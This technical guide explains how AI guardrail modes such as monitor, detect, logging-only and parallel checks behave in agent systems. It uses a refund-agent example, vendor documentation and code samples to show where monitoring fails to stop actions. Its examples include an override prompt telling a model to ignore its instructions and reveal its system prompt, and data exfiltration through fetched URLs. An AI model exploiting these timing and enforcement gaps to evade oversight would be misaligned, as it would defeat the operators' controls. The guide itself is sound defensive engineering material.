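# What AI safeguard modes promise: monitor-only, advisory, non-blocking and logging modes in integrated systems

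## Safeguard modes and what their names leave open

A safeguard is a component that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions to prevent harm. Vendors usually call it a "guardrail". Some safeguards compare text with a list of patterns, while others run a classifier or prompt a second language model for a judgment. An integrator is a team that builds another organisation's safeguard into its own system. It normally has to choose a mode, which is a setting that controls when the safeguard runs and what happens in response to its result.

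In many modes, the safeguard records or returns what it finds but doesn't stop anything itself. Vendors give these modes names like "monitor", "detect", "advisory" and "logging-only", which sound clear enough that a team may never check what the mode does. If the team assumes "monitor" means that someone or something will step in, it will be wrong about how its system behaves.

### One request, step by step

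Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model with tools that include one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for their £40 back.

1. An input check inspects the customer's message, for instance for attempts to override the agent's instructions.
2. The shop's program sends the message to the model, together with the shop's instructions and the earlier conversation.
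3. The model produces a tool call: a structured request with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount.
4. A tool check inspects the call. Does the order belong to this customer, and is the amount within the limit?
5. The program runs the call, the payment provider sends the money, and the result goes back to the model.
6. The model writes a reply to say that the refund is on its way.
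7. An output check inspects the reply before the customer gets it.

A hook is a point where a program calls outside code, such as a safeguard. This agent has three hooks, at steps 1, 4 and 7.

The money moves at step 5. Until then, the refund is only text that the program can discard. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the approval, cancel and timeout features in six agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents), calls the moment of transfer the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the effect on its own. An output check at step 7 can hold back the sentence that announces the refund, but by then the customer has the money.

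### Verdict and enforcement

A safeguard's verdict is its conclusion about one item, such as "allowed" or "flagged". Enforcement is the separate step that acts on the verdict, for example by cancelling the tool call. The two steps may run in different code, sometimes operated by different companies. Cisco AI Defense, for instance, records a verdict with a severity and a reason in both of its modes, but returns a block only in "action" mode. A verdict can also be more than a yes or no. The tool check in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass a call, block it, or send back a correction that the agent uses to revise its plan.

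An experiment in *LEANGUARD* (2026) illustrates how much depends on enforcement. The guard checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The researchers first let agents work without the guard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, then ran the policy over the recorded episodes. At least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 episodes, had gone through and changed data. This amounts to an observe-only run, since the policy's verdicts on these calls were sound but came too late to block them. With the guard in force, no call that the policy denied went through. The way the guard refused calls also affected task completion. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when it gave feedback with its denials and 68.9% when it only refused. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

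The main reason to run a safeguard without letting it block anything is the risk of false alarms. A shop that handles 5,000 honest refund requests a day and blocks 1% of them by mistake turns away 50 customers a day, and it cannot know the rate before it has tried the safeguard on its own traffic. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a content filter at its highest strength, which blocks text even when its confidence that the text is harmful is low. An observe-only trial shows the integrator what that setting would block. Tetrate advises customers to start every new guardrail this way, and in Speakeasy's *Guardrails* it is the default.

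The other reason is to avoid delay. A check that has to finish before the request can continue adds its running time to every request, and a check by a second language model can be slow. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes a mode that avoids this wait by scanning the request and its reply in the background after the call has finished. The two reasons favour different designs. A check used to count false alarms can sit in the path of the request, where it could block as soon as someone changes the setting. Avoiding delay means moving the check out of that path, so it can't stop the refund even if it flags a problem.

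### Five questions

The name of a mode usually indicates only whether the safeguard blocks, but an integrator needs answers to five questions.

1. *When does the check run, relative to the action?* A check that finishes at step 4 can prevent the refund. A check that starts at step 4 but runs alongside the payment may not finish in time. Even the word "block" does not settle the matter: on Merge, a platform through which agents call outside services, a block before the run cancels the call, while a block after it only keeps the result from the agent. In the shop, the second kind would leave the customer with the money and the agent with an error message.

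2. *Who acts on a positive verdict?* It may be the safeguard, the integrator's own code, a person who reads a dashboard, or nobody. *ADR-003* (2026), a design note from a small database project, describes a mode that converts a denial into advice. If the shop's program contains no line that reads the advice, the refund goes out.

3. *What happens if the check fails?* Safeguards crash, time out and lose their network connection. A system that then lets the action go ahead fails open; one that stops it fails closed. The choice need not follow from the mode. idelchi, the developer of a small agent tool, made it a separate setting, which by default fails closed in blocking mode and open in logging mode.

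4. *What can the check see?* Its coverage is the set of messages, fields, tools and routes that it receives for inspection. An input check that receives only the latest message will miss an instruction that someone planted three messages earlier. Coverage can also be empty: in API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, a guardrail that nobody has attached to any traffic is a valid configuration and inspects nothing.

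5. *Who has verified all this?* Documentation describes intended behaviour. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a synthesis of research on evaluating and governing agents, points out that users may need evidence that a guardrail actually ran before the response or action. Such evidence is harder to get when another company runs the safeguard. Redpanda, which builds Amazon's guardrails into its own product, keeps an audit log that names the guardrail behind a block for some model providers but not for Amazon's own service.

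A bad answer to one question can leave an action unguarded even if the other answers are good. For example, a check that runs in time, cancels what it flags and fails closed will not prevent any refunds if it doesn't cover the refund tool.

### The labels

The table sets common labels beside the questions they leave open. Where a row names a product, the description holds for that product only.

| Label | What it means | What it leaves open |
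|---|---|---|
| monitor | At API7, content passes unchanged and a record shows what blocking would have done | Who reads the record, and how soon |
| detect | At AWS, the finding comes back in a trace and the guardrail takes no action | Whether the integrator's code looks at the trace |
| annotate | In ordinary usage, a note travels along with the item | Whether anyone reads the note before the action |
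| observe | At Cisco AI Defense, findings go into a log and traffic continues | What happens to traffic if the safeguard is down |
| logging-only | At LiteLLM, the scan follows the call and never blocks it | Which messages the scan covers |
| advisory | In ordinary usage, the finding is advice to a person or another component | Whether the recipient has to act on it |
| non-blocking | A statement about delay, effect or error handling | Which of the three |

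"Non-blocking" is the most likely of these names to mislead. Programmers have long used it for an operation that does not make the caller wait. For content filters, it means that the filter flags content but does not stop it. It can also describe error handling. The documentation of Agent Guardrails, a small project that monitors an agent's financial transactions, describes a pipeline that "never blocks on an LLM failure", meaning that fixed rules supply a verdict when the judging model times out. The same pipeline can pause the agent if the verdict is bad enough, so it is not non-blocking in the content-filter sense.

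A check can also be blocking in the programmer's sense, meaning that the program waits for it, without being able to stop an action. For example, a tool check could hold up each refund for half a second, reach a verdict, and let the refund through regardless. Khan measured a related case in one framework, where a timeout kept the calling program waiting past its deadline while the tool's effect took place anyway.

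### Mode error

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this kind of confusion a mode error. A person does what would be right if the device were in one mode when it is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, examined the problem in airliner cockpits, where pilots had at least five ways to change altitude through the automation. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, treats such errors as a breakdown between person and machine, in which the person loses track of the mode and the machine handles the same input differently depending on the mode.

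Sarter and Woods asked twenty airline pilots to fly a simulated mission with events designed to test their knowledge of the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of them did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling engine thrust, so they did not disengage it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what was going on. Johnson and Pritchett (2007) found a similar problem in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*. An experimenter deliberately triggered the wrong descent mode during one simulated approach, and 10 of 12 pilots failed to detect the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off its path.

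It is uncertain how far this applies to AI safeguards. Unlike a pilot in an aborted takeoff, an integrator has time to read the manual, but gets less feedback. A refund agent whose tool check is in monitor mode looks the same as one whose check is in block mode until the agent attempts a forbidden refund, which may not happen for months.

Several pilots entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. An integrator who defines a guardrail but forgets to attach it makes much the same mistake. Sarter and Woods also blame displays that do not clearly show the automation's state, and a configuration file can have the same fault. In AI Agent Assembly, an agent's own setting overrides the policy's general one, so an agent may be only under observation even when the general setting is "enforce".

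### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of what anyone can learn about a safeguard comes from its documentation, which is the best source for what the vendor intends but a weak one for what an assembled system does. Bug and incident reports show actual failures, but only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Khan collected 13 public cases from three issue trackers to support laboratory findings about actions that ran twice or ran after a cancellation. Khan treats these cases as a lower bound on how often such failures happen.

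There are a few measurement studies. Khan's main one examines mechanisms related to safeguards, such as the approval gate that pauses an agent until a person decides. Khan argues that an operator who writes "require approval before issuing a refund" means that no refund happens until they approve it. In all five frameworks that had this kind of gate, another action in the same step could take effect during the pause. This gap did not show up in realistic customer-service episodes, because the models made their changes one at a time. Khan also inferred what operators expect from documentation, practitioners' guides and a maintainer's bug report, rather than asking them.

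*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. Of these, 82% had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement that the researchers had derived for that place without reference to its code. An all-or-nothing standard is bound to produce a low figure, but the gap still suggests that having a check is poor evidence that the check is adequate.

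There is less evidence on how people understand these systems. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from coding agents. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. These are self-assessments, and the study was about permission prompts. The nearest thing to a controlled study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approval of each action or automated review, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that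 occurred.

No published controlled study appears to have tested how developers interpret "monitor", "advisory" or "non-blocking". Evidence from cockpits and related software makes it plausible to infer that integrators misread these names, but nobody has measured how often they do. The aviation experiments would be easy enough to adapt. Researchers could give integrators a working refund agent whose tool check is in monitor mode, ask them whether a forbidden refund would go through, and then submit one.

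## Find out whether the check finishes before the action

Whether a verdict arrives before the action takes effect depends on how fast the check runs and on what the rest of the system does in the meantime.

In a sequential check, the program waits for the verdict before it takes the next step. In a parallel check, the program starts the check and the next step at the same time. An after-the-fact check starts after the step ends, often in the background. Vstorm's *Async Guardrails*, the manual for an add-on to the agent framework Pydantic AI, gives the delay in each case. If the check takes time *c* and the model takes time *m*, the user waits *c* + *m* with a sequential check, the longer of the two with a parallel check, and *m* alone with an after-the-fact check.

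A sequential input check can prevent everything that comes after it, including the model call and its cost, the refund, and the reply. It can also change the input, for instance by blacking out a card number before the model gets it. A parallel check runs too late to do this. *feat: input and output guardrails* (dsfaccini, 2026) proposes guards for Pydantic AI that can rewrite a prompt only in sequential mode, because a parallel guard runs alongside a model call that has already started with the original text. Fiddler's guardrail for personal data and secrets can likewise only accept or reject a request in parallel mode.

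A parallel check can prevent only what the system has not yet done when the verdict arrives, and this can differ from one request to the next. A check that runs after the system has acted can't prevent anything in the request it inspects, but it may still be worth having. For example, a shop that learns of a bad refund within a minute can refuse the same customer's next refund request.

The names are unreliable here too. Vstorm calls the after-the-fact option "async post" in one library and "monitoring" in another. "Parallel" can also mean that several checks run alongside one another, as it does in NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* and Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*. Traefik's gateway holds the model's reply while all the guards inspect it, so its "parallel" guards finish before the reply is delivered.

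### The OpenAI Agents SDK

A check that runs in parallel with an agent can surprise the people who install it, as has happened with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents. An input guardrail in the SDK inspects the user's message and can set off a "tripwire", an error that ends the agent's run. By default, the guardrail and the agent start at the same time.

In March 2025, when the library was at version 0.0.7, *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025) proposed finishing the check before starting the agent. rach's example was an agent with access to a file system and a guardrail against deleting files. The guardrail might trip, and the agent might delete the file anyway. A maintainer closed the proposal three days later, saying that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that anyone who wanted the other order could run the check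 in their own code before starting the agent. When rach asked why, the maintainer said the existing order reduced delay, because the agent has already made progress if the guardrail finds nothing.

A second user, adeelmc, reported the problem with version 0.1.0 in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*. The user expected a tripped guardrail to stop the agent at once, with no tool calls. The error appeared correctly, but OpenAI's record of the run showed tools executing after it.

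rach and adeelmc described different faults. rach described a race, in which a tool can finish before any verdict exists, and the only fix is to make the tool wait. adeelmc described a failure to stop, in which tools ran despite the verdict. Better cancellation can fix that without changing the order in which the check and the tools run.

To address the race between the check and the action, the maintainers kept parallel execution as the default but added a setting, `run_in_parallel`, that an integrator can turn off. In the documentation for the setting, RVV-karma (2025) recommends parallel mode for low delay and blocking mode to save money and avoid races. RVV-karma had split this text from the code change at a reviewer's request, so that it could be added after the release.

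OpenAI addressed the failure to stop in two later releases. Version 0.8.0 cancels the model's task when a parallel input guardrail trips, and version 0.14.1 prevents further tools from running in a streamed run after a known tripwire. Both changes leave less time for a tool to run before the check stops it, but neither can undo a call that has finished, and they may not stop one that has started. Version 0.8.0 also moved ordinary Python tools onto separate threads. Python has no general way to stop a thread from outside, so a refund function that is already running will normally finish.

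OpenAI's guardrails still run in parallel with the model by default. *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version, lists `runInParallel: true` as the default and warns that the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools" by the time a guardrail trips. Further down, the same page accurately says that a tripwire "halts execution", but a reader who starts there could easily conclude that nothing has happened yet. *Guardrails and human review*, a more general OpenAI guide, explicitly turns the setting off in both the JavaScript and Python versions of its blocking guardrail example. For Python, OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* lists no change to this default among the breaking changes up to version 0.13.0.

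An integrator should still set `run_in_parallel` explicitly instead of relying on the default. The library changes quickly (version 0.26.0 was released on 24 November 2026; OpenAI, 2026), and secondary sources can be wrong. A Tessl reference for version 0.6.0 lists the default as false, while OpenAI documents it as true. Anyone who built a refund agent from that reference would wrongly believe that the check came first.

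### The race in milliseconds

Suppose the shop's refund agent has an input check that takes 800 ms and no other safeguard. The agent begins the refund call 500 ms after starting, completes it at 600 ms, and has the full reply ready at 2,000 ms. A dishonest customer asks for a refund on somebody else's order, in a message that the check will flag.

In parallel mode, the check and the agent both start at 0 ms. The program calls the payment provider at 500 ms, and the provider has sent the customer £40 by 600 ms. The check finishes at 800 ms and trips the guardrail, so the customer sees an error message even though the payment went through.

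In sequential mode, the check runs alone for the first 800 ms and flags the message, so the agent never starts. This protection makes an honest customer wait longer, because the agent's 2,000 ms run begins only after the check finishes.

| | Sequential | Parallel | After the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer has the reply at | 2,800 ms | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Verdict on the dishonest request at | 800 ms | 800 ms | 2,800 ms |
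| Money moved | No | Yes, at 600 ms | Yes, at 600 ms |
| Agent's tokens spent on the dishonest request | None | Those used by 800 ms, or all of them if the program does not cancel the model call | All |
| What the dishonest customer reads | A refusal | A refusal | The full reply |

Providers charge for a model's work by the token, which is a small piece of text. If the check also uses a model, its tokens add to the total in every column. Cancelling at 800 ms also saves less than you might expect from the timing, because by then the program has sent the conversation to the model twice, once to get the tool call and once with the result of the refund, and the provider can charge for both. Vstorm promises "no tokens wasted" when a parallel check fails before the model finishes, but this can be true only of tokens the model has not yet processed.

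With these figures, a parallel check reliably prevents the refund only if it finishes within 500 ms. Between 500 and 600 ms the outcome is uncertain, because the payment provider may already have the request, and cancelling the agent's task does not recall the request. After 600 ms the refund is past what Khan calls the commit point.

Average times are a poor guide to whether the check finishes first. If a check takes 300 ms on average but one in twenty takes longer than 600 ms, about one dishonest request in twenty will get its refund, and a customer who is refused can try again. The agent's speed matters too. If the shop switches to a quicker model that produces the tool call at 200 ms, the same 300 ms check will finish too late, even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

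As a compromise between the two modes, the program can let the agent start at once but hold the refund call until the verdict is in. The agent then reaches the refund at 500 ms, waits until 800 ms, and delivers its reply at 2,300 ms. An honest customer who wants a refund waits an extra 300 ms instead of 800, and a customer who asks only about opening hours waits no longer than in parallel mode. OpenAI's guide similarly advises integrators to put validation "next to the tool that creates the side effect". For this purpose, the SDK has tool guardrails, which run before a tool call and can reject it, and approvals, which pause the run until somebody decides. An integrator could write a tool guardrail that waits for the input check's verdict, at least for the kinds of tool that such guardrails cover.

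### What LiteLLM's during_call holds back

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes a program's requests on to models from many companies. Its `during_call` mode starts checking the input in parallel with the model call. Two pages of its documentation seem to contradict each other about what happens next.

LiteLLM's general page groups `during_call` with the modes that enforce and states that the gateway holds the reply until the check is complete. Its page on one safeguard, *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, lists the mode's typical use as "Low-latency monitoring without blocking". It adds that the running model call isn't cancelled when the check finds a problem, so the integrator pays for the whole call even if the user gets only an error message.

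Both descriptions can be true, because they concern different things that a check might block. `during_call` can block delivery of the reply but not the model call, which starts immediately and runs to its end. Whether it blocks the reply depends on a separate setting for flagged requests. The gateway returns an error in place of the reply if this is set to "block", and only writes to a log if it is set to "monitor". "Monitoring without blocking" is therefore a fair description of `during_call` combined with "monitor", the only setting that LiteLLM recommends for this mode with Gray Swan's safeguard. For blocking, LiteLLM recommends checks before and after the call.

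Even the combination with "monitor" can add delay if the gateway waits for the check, as the general page implies. A check that takes 800 ms adds no delay to a 2,000 ms model call running at the same time, but it would add 500 ms to a 300 ms call. In the Gray Swan integration, a check can run for 30 seconds before it times out, unless the integrator changes the limit.

The result for the refund agent is better than the phrase "without blocking" suggests. In OpenAI's SDK, the parallel check runs alongside the agent, including its tools, but in LiteLLM it runs alongside a single model call. If the shop's own program executes the tools, it can't start one until it receives the model's reply, which the gateway holds until the check finishes. With `during_call` set to "block", the model finishes writing its tool call at 500 ms, the verdict arrives at 800 ms, and the program receives an error,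 so the refund never starts. For an honest customer, the check adds 300 ms to the first model call. It adds nothing to the second, which lasts 1,400 ms, because the check finishes before the model does. The reply arrives at 2,300 ms, the same total as in the compromise above.

That calculation assumes that the system behaves as documented, that the gateway delivers the reply in one piece, and that the model's provider doesn't run the tool during the model call. If the provider did, the tool would have run before the gateway had a reply to hold back.

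A check that runs after the model call can still run before the action. With LiteLLM's `post_call` mode and the "block" setting, Gray Swan's safeguard inspects the tool call in a finished reply. If it flags the call, the gateway returns an error instead of passing the reply on. No refund has been issued at that point, because the tool call is still only text. Vendors usually define "before" and "after" relative to the model call, so the integrator has to find out whether a mode's check finishes before the payment.

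### Replies that appear as the model writes them

Many applications stream their replies, showing the user the text piece by piece while the model is still writing. In these applications, the action to prevent is the display of the text, which begins almost at once.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to filter a streamed reply on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. In the default mode, the service buffers the text, runs the content filter on it, and releases it in chunks if it passes, so the reply goes through many sequential checks. In the alternative mode, called Asynchronous Filter, the service sends each token immediately and runs the filter in parallel, so the filter adds no delay.

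But a verdict can arrive after the user has read the text. Microsoft guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content, or roughly 160 English words, after which the stream stops. At an output speed of 200 characters a second, the text could stay on screen for five seconds before the application receives the signal. The limit gives some protection against a long harmful passage but very little against a short one, such as another customer's name and address, which can fit into 60 characters.

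Microsoft gives an example in which a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The application receives the beginning of the song, then a message reporting no hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence, and then a message stopping the output because it contains protected material. Both messages refer to characters 65 to 1,056. Such messages apply only to text that the service has already sent, so close to 1,000 characters had gone out before the stop. Microsoft also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment might not cover protected material that the filter flags retroactively.

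The service can stop a stream, but it can't remove text from a user's screen. Microsoft leaves that to the integrator and strongly recommends that applications read the filter's messages and redact content or show other safety information. In practice, the integrator has to build several things:

- *A listener that stays open.* In Microsoft's sample of a harmless reply, the last filter result arrives after the message that marks the reply as finished. An application that stops reading at that message would miss a late verdict.
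- *A way to find the text.* The filter gives its findings as character positions, counted from the beginning of the prompt. The application has to convert these into positions in the reply, or remove the whole reply.
- *The removal itself.* The application has to replace what is on the screen, and preferably tell the user why the text has disappeared.
- *A clean-up of copies.* The same text may be in the conversation history, from which the program would send it back to the model with the next message. It may also be in logs, notifications or another system.

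Integrators have no way to retract some text, for example if the application has already read it aloud or sent it as a text message. The setting also applies to a whole deployment, Microsoft's term for a configured instance of a model, so a team that turns it on for one application should check which others use the same deployment.

Azure makes the choice explicit, but in other products streaming can turn a preventive check into an after-the-fact one without any change to the safeguard's mode. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, a guide to connecting the company's safeguard to the LiteLLM gateway, warns that the gateway runs the output check on a streamed reply only after it has delivered the pieces. A "block" verdict is then "detection after the fact, not prevention". NeuralTrust suggests either turning streaming off on the routes where prevention matters or writing code that holds the pieces until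 the verdict is in. The program that sends the request normally decides whether to stream. A developer who turns streaming on to make a chat window feel faster may not know that the output check can then no longer stop a reply from reaching the user. dsfaccini's output guard has a similar limit because it screens only the final output, after partial text has reached the caller.

OpenAI's *Examples*, for a separate guardrails library, labels the two options "Streaming (fast)" and "Blocking (slow)". The explanations beside the labels are clear enough, but a developer who reads only the labels would be choosing by speed rather than by whether the check finishes first.

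### When a parallel check is good enough

Some checks should run in parallel with the action. Nearly all of a shop's customers are honest, and a sequential check makes each of them wait. With 5,000 requests a day, a delay of 800 ms adds up to about 67 minutes of waiting, and each customer waits 40% longer for a reply. If the check flags ten of those requests, a parallel check wastes at most the tokens of ten runs. OpenAI's maintainer had this trade-off in mind when replying to rach, and OpenAI's guide recommends parallel guardrails where low delay matters more than avoiding "speculative work", which the system may have to throw away.

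The argument holds as long as the system can discard the work. An agent that only looks up orders and drafts an answer meets this condition if the program holds the answer until the check finishes. If the check trips, the program discards the draft and the customer never sees it. Streaming is acceptable under similar conditions. Microsoft suggests the Asynchronous Filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, where users want speed and the integrator can redact text after it appears. It suggests the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

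Developers disagree on which mode should be the default. OpenAI's SDK and one of Vstorm's libraries default to parallel, whereas dsfaccini's design for Pydantic AI defaults to sequential and treats parallel mode as a deliberate choice to use more tokens for speed. The sequential default seems better for agents with tools, because an integrator who overlooks it will probably notice that the agent is slow. With an overlooked parallel default, the agent works well until somebody abuses it.

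Running a check in parallel also saves less time than the 800 ms example might suggest. A pattern check may take a few milliseconds, so no customer will notice if it runs first. The choice between parallel and sequential matters mainly for checks by a second model. A system can use both, with a quick sequential check on every refund call and a slow parallel check on the whole conversation.

The hardest part is being sure that nothing irreversible can happen. Tools that appear only to read can have effects outside the system. If an agent can fetch web pages, an attacker may get it to put a customer's details into a web address, and requesting that address sends the details out. An agent's tools can also change over time. A shop may launch its agent with only order lookup and have good reasons to run the check in parallel. If it adds a refund tool six months later and the setting stays the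 same, the agent could send money before the check finishes.

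## Find out who acts on a verdict

Even a timely verdict prevents nothing unless a person or program acts on it. Some safeguards leave that step to the integrator's program. This can be the better design, since the shop knows things a cloud provider doesn't, such as whether it has already refunded an order. But acting on the verdict then depends on code that the vendor never sees.

### Amazon Bedrock: NONE does not mean clean

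Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running language models, and its guardrails can check prompts, responses or any other text that a program submits. When a guardrail finds something, it can block the content, mask it (for personal data only) or, in detect mode, only report it. Prompts and responses have separate settings, so the same guardrail can block harmful input while only reporting harmful output.

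Each finding has two fields that are easy to confuse. `detected` records whether the text broke the guardrail's rules, and `action` records what the guardrail did about it. AWS's sample finding for violent content in detect mode contains both `"detected": true` and `"action": "NONE"`, which means the guardrail detected violence but left the text alone.

The response as a whole also has an `action` field, whose value is either `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` or `NONE`, according to *ApplyGuardrail*, AWS's reference page for the call that checks a text. If every check is in detect mode, the guardrail never intervenes, so the value is `NONE` for clean and harmful text alike. A programmer who has worked only with blocking guardrails will have learned that `NONE` means clean text. *Amazon Bedrock GUARDRAIL 拦截教程*, a Chinese tutorial by cloudsmithy, explains the overall `NONE` as "no rule violated, let through",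 though it correctly explains that `NONE` on a single rule means detection without action.

Suppose the shop checks customers' messages in detect mode and wants a member of staff to handle any that the guardrail flags. This code gets it wrong:

```python
result = bedrock.apply_guardrail(
    guardrailIdentifier=GUARDRAIL_ID,
    guardrailVersion="1",
    source="INPUT",
    content=[{"text": {"text": message}}],
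)

if result["action"] == "NONE":   # also true for flagged messages
    run_agent(message)
else:
    send_to_staff(message)
```

The program never reaches `send_to_staff`, and every flagged message goes to the agent. The corrected version looks at the findings:

```python
result = bedrock.apply_guardrail(
    guardrailIdentifier=GUARDRAIL_ID,
    guardrailVersion="1",
    source="INPUT",
    content=[{"text": {"text": message}}],
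    outputScope="FULL",
)

found = [
    entry
    for assessment in result["assessments"]
    for policy in assessment.values()
    for entries in policy.values() if isinstance(entries, list)
    for entry in entries
    if isinstance(entry, dict) and entry.get("detected")
]

if found or result["action"] != "NONE":
    send_to_staff(message)
else:
    run_agent(message)
```

The loop goes through the results of every type of check and keeps only the entries where `detected` is true, because the `FULL` setting also returns entries for things the guardrail checked for but didn't detect. The code still tests `action` so that it will work if somebody later switches the guardrail to blocking.

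`FULL` doesn't apply to word filters or custom text patterns, so the shop should submit a test message for each and confirm that a finding comes back. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists `action` as a required field but `detected` as optional. The code above treats a missing `detected` value as "not detected", so the shop should also log any entry without one.

If the shop uses detect mode only to count false alarms, the program should record `found` and run the agent either way. The first version of the code fails even at this because it discards the findings.

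A program can make the same mistake when it asks Bedrock to run the model and the guardrail in a single call. The sample code in Classmethod's *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の検出アクションで Detect モードが利用可能になりました*, a Japanese article on the launch of detect mode, prints the guardrail's trace only if the model stopped because the guardrail intervened, which never happens in detect mode. The sample also prints the whole response, so a person running it could still see the finding, but a program that copied only the condition would miss it.

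### InvokeGuardrailChecks: scores and no decision

In June 2026, AWS released InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface that checks text but never blocks it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) presents it as a tool for agents that take dozens of steps per request, with different risks at each step. The calling program sends text and selects from three checks, which cover harmful content, attacks on the model's instructions, and personal data. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* states that the caller sets the threshold and takes the action.

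This removes the ambiguity of `NONE`, since the response has no `action` field to misread. It also leaves a program that ignores the scores with no protection. The caller has to make at least four decisions.

The first is which checks to run at which step. For the refund agent, a check for attacks belongs on the customer's message, and a check for personal data on the reply. None of the checks can verify that an order belongs to the customer requesting the refund. A polite request for somebody else's refund could score zero in every category, so the shop still needs its own rule at the tool call.

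Next, the caller has to decide which scores count. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, submitted a message telling the model to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt. The message scored 1.0 for both "jailbreak" and "prompt leakage", but 0.0 for "prompt injection". Many people think of all such attacks as prompt injection, and a programmer who tested only that score for this reason would let the message through. It is safer to act on the highest of the three scores.

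The third decision is the threshold. Jinno compared five hostile sentences in English with Japanese equivalents. Four scored lower in Japanese, and the fifth, an attack on the system prompt, scored the same in both languages. "People like you do not deserve respect" scored 0.6 for insults in English and 0.2 in Japanese, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch the English version and miss the Japanese one. Five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but a shop with customers in several languages has reason to test each language before choosing a threshold. The scores for harmful content and attacks measure severity, while the score for personal data measures the service's confidence that it has found some, so a threshold of 0.8 that suits one may not suit the other.

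Finally, the caller has to choose what happens above the threshold. AWS suggests blocking, retrying, or sending the case to a person, among other options. A program might refuse at 0.8 and above, ask a member of staff between 0.4 and 0.8, and continue below 0.4. If 2% of the shop's 5,000 daily requests fall into the middle band and each takes three minutes to review, staff will need five hours a day to review them. If nobody has been given that time, unread findings will pile up and customers will be left waiting for refunds.

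### Azure OpenAI: annotate or filter

Microsoft's guardrails for models on Azure, including OpenAI models, offer two actions, "Annotate" and "Annotate and block". Both attach the service's findings to the response, but only the second stops anything.

For optional checks, such as those for attacks and copyrighted material, the findings have the fields `detected` and `filtered`. Microsoft gives an example in which a model's reply matches code from a public GitHub repository. The finding has `detected` set to true and `filtered` set to false, and includes the repository's address and a placeholder for its licence. The rest of the response looks like any complete reply, with the text present and "stop" as the stated reason for finishing.

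When the service does filter content, the effect on the program is obvious. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a prompt that triggers the filter produces an error instead of a reply. If the filter catches the reply, the finish reason changes to "content_filter" and the text is usually missing. An integrator who tests only with blocking turned on will therefore write code that handles errors and missing text but not annotations.

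An annotation can also leave the integrator with a duty to display the information the service supplies. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications that display matched code also display the source, and warns that its copyright protection for customers may depend on compliance with the licence.

For the four main harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), the service returns a severity of safe, low, medium or high instead of a `detected` field, and the integrator has to compare that severity with `filtered`. The table shows how the same three outcomes appear in each format.

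| Outcome | Bedrock content filter | Azure, optional checks | Azure, main harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and blocked | `detected` true, `action` BLOCKED | `detected` true, `filtered` true | severity above safe, `filtered` true |
| Found and let through | `detected` true, `action` NONE | `detected` true, `filtered` false | severity above safe, `filtered` false |
| Not found | `detected` false, `action` NONE | `detected` false, `filtered` false | severity safe, `filtered` false |

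In every format, a program that reads only `action` or `filtered` cannot distinguish the second row from the third. For the main harm categories, the case in the second row can occur even in a guardrail that blocks. The filter in Microsoft's sample code blocks medium- and high-severity content but lets low-severity content through.

Customers can't always choose annotation without blocking. Microsoft requires them to get approval before they turn off blocking for the main harm categories. For agents built on its platform, whose guardrails are still in preview, it supports only "Annotate and block". A customer that has run its model in annotate mode therefore can't assume that it can observe an agent the same way. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's, but Microsoft doesn't explain in its overview what happens to an inherited control that is set to annotate, so the customer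 should test this before launch.

### LiteLLM's logging_only

Bedrock and Azure return their findings to the program that made the request, which can still act on them. LiteLLM's `logging_only` mode scans in the background after the call and returns no verdict to the program. LiteLLM instead records each verdict in the `guardrail_information` field of its spend log, the gateway's record of each request and its cost. This includes verdicts that would have blocked the call in another mode. The Guardrails Monitor dashboard counts the verdicts.

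In this mode, a verdict can therefore reach only a person or program that monitors the log or dashboard. By the time it does, the refund agent may already have sent the money.

By default, the gateway scans the request and then the reply. If the first scan flags the request or fails with an error, the gateway doesn't scan the reply. This would make sense in a blocking mode, where a flagged request never gets a reply, but in `logging_only` mode the model has already answered and the conversation continues. If the scan flags a customer's attempt to manipulate the agent, the log will record the attempt but won't contain a verdict on the agent's reply.

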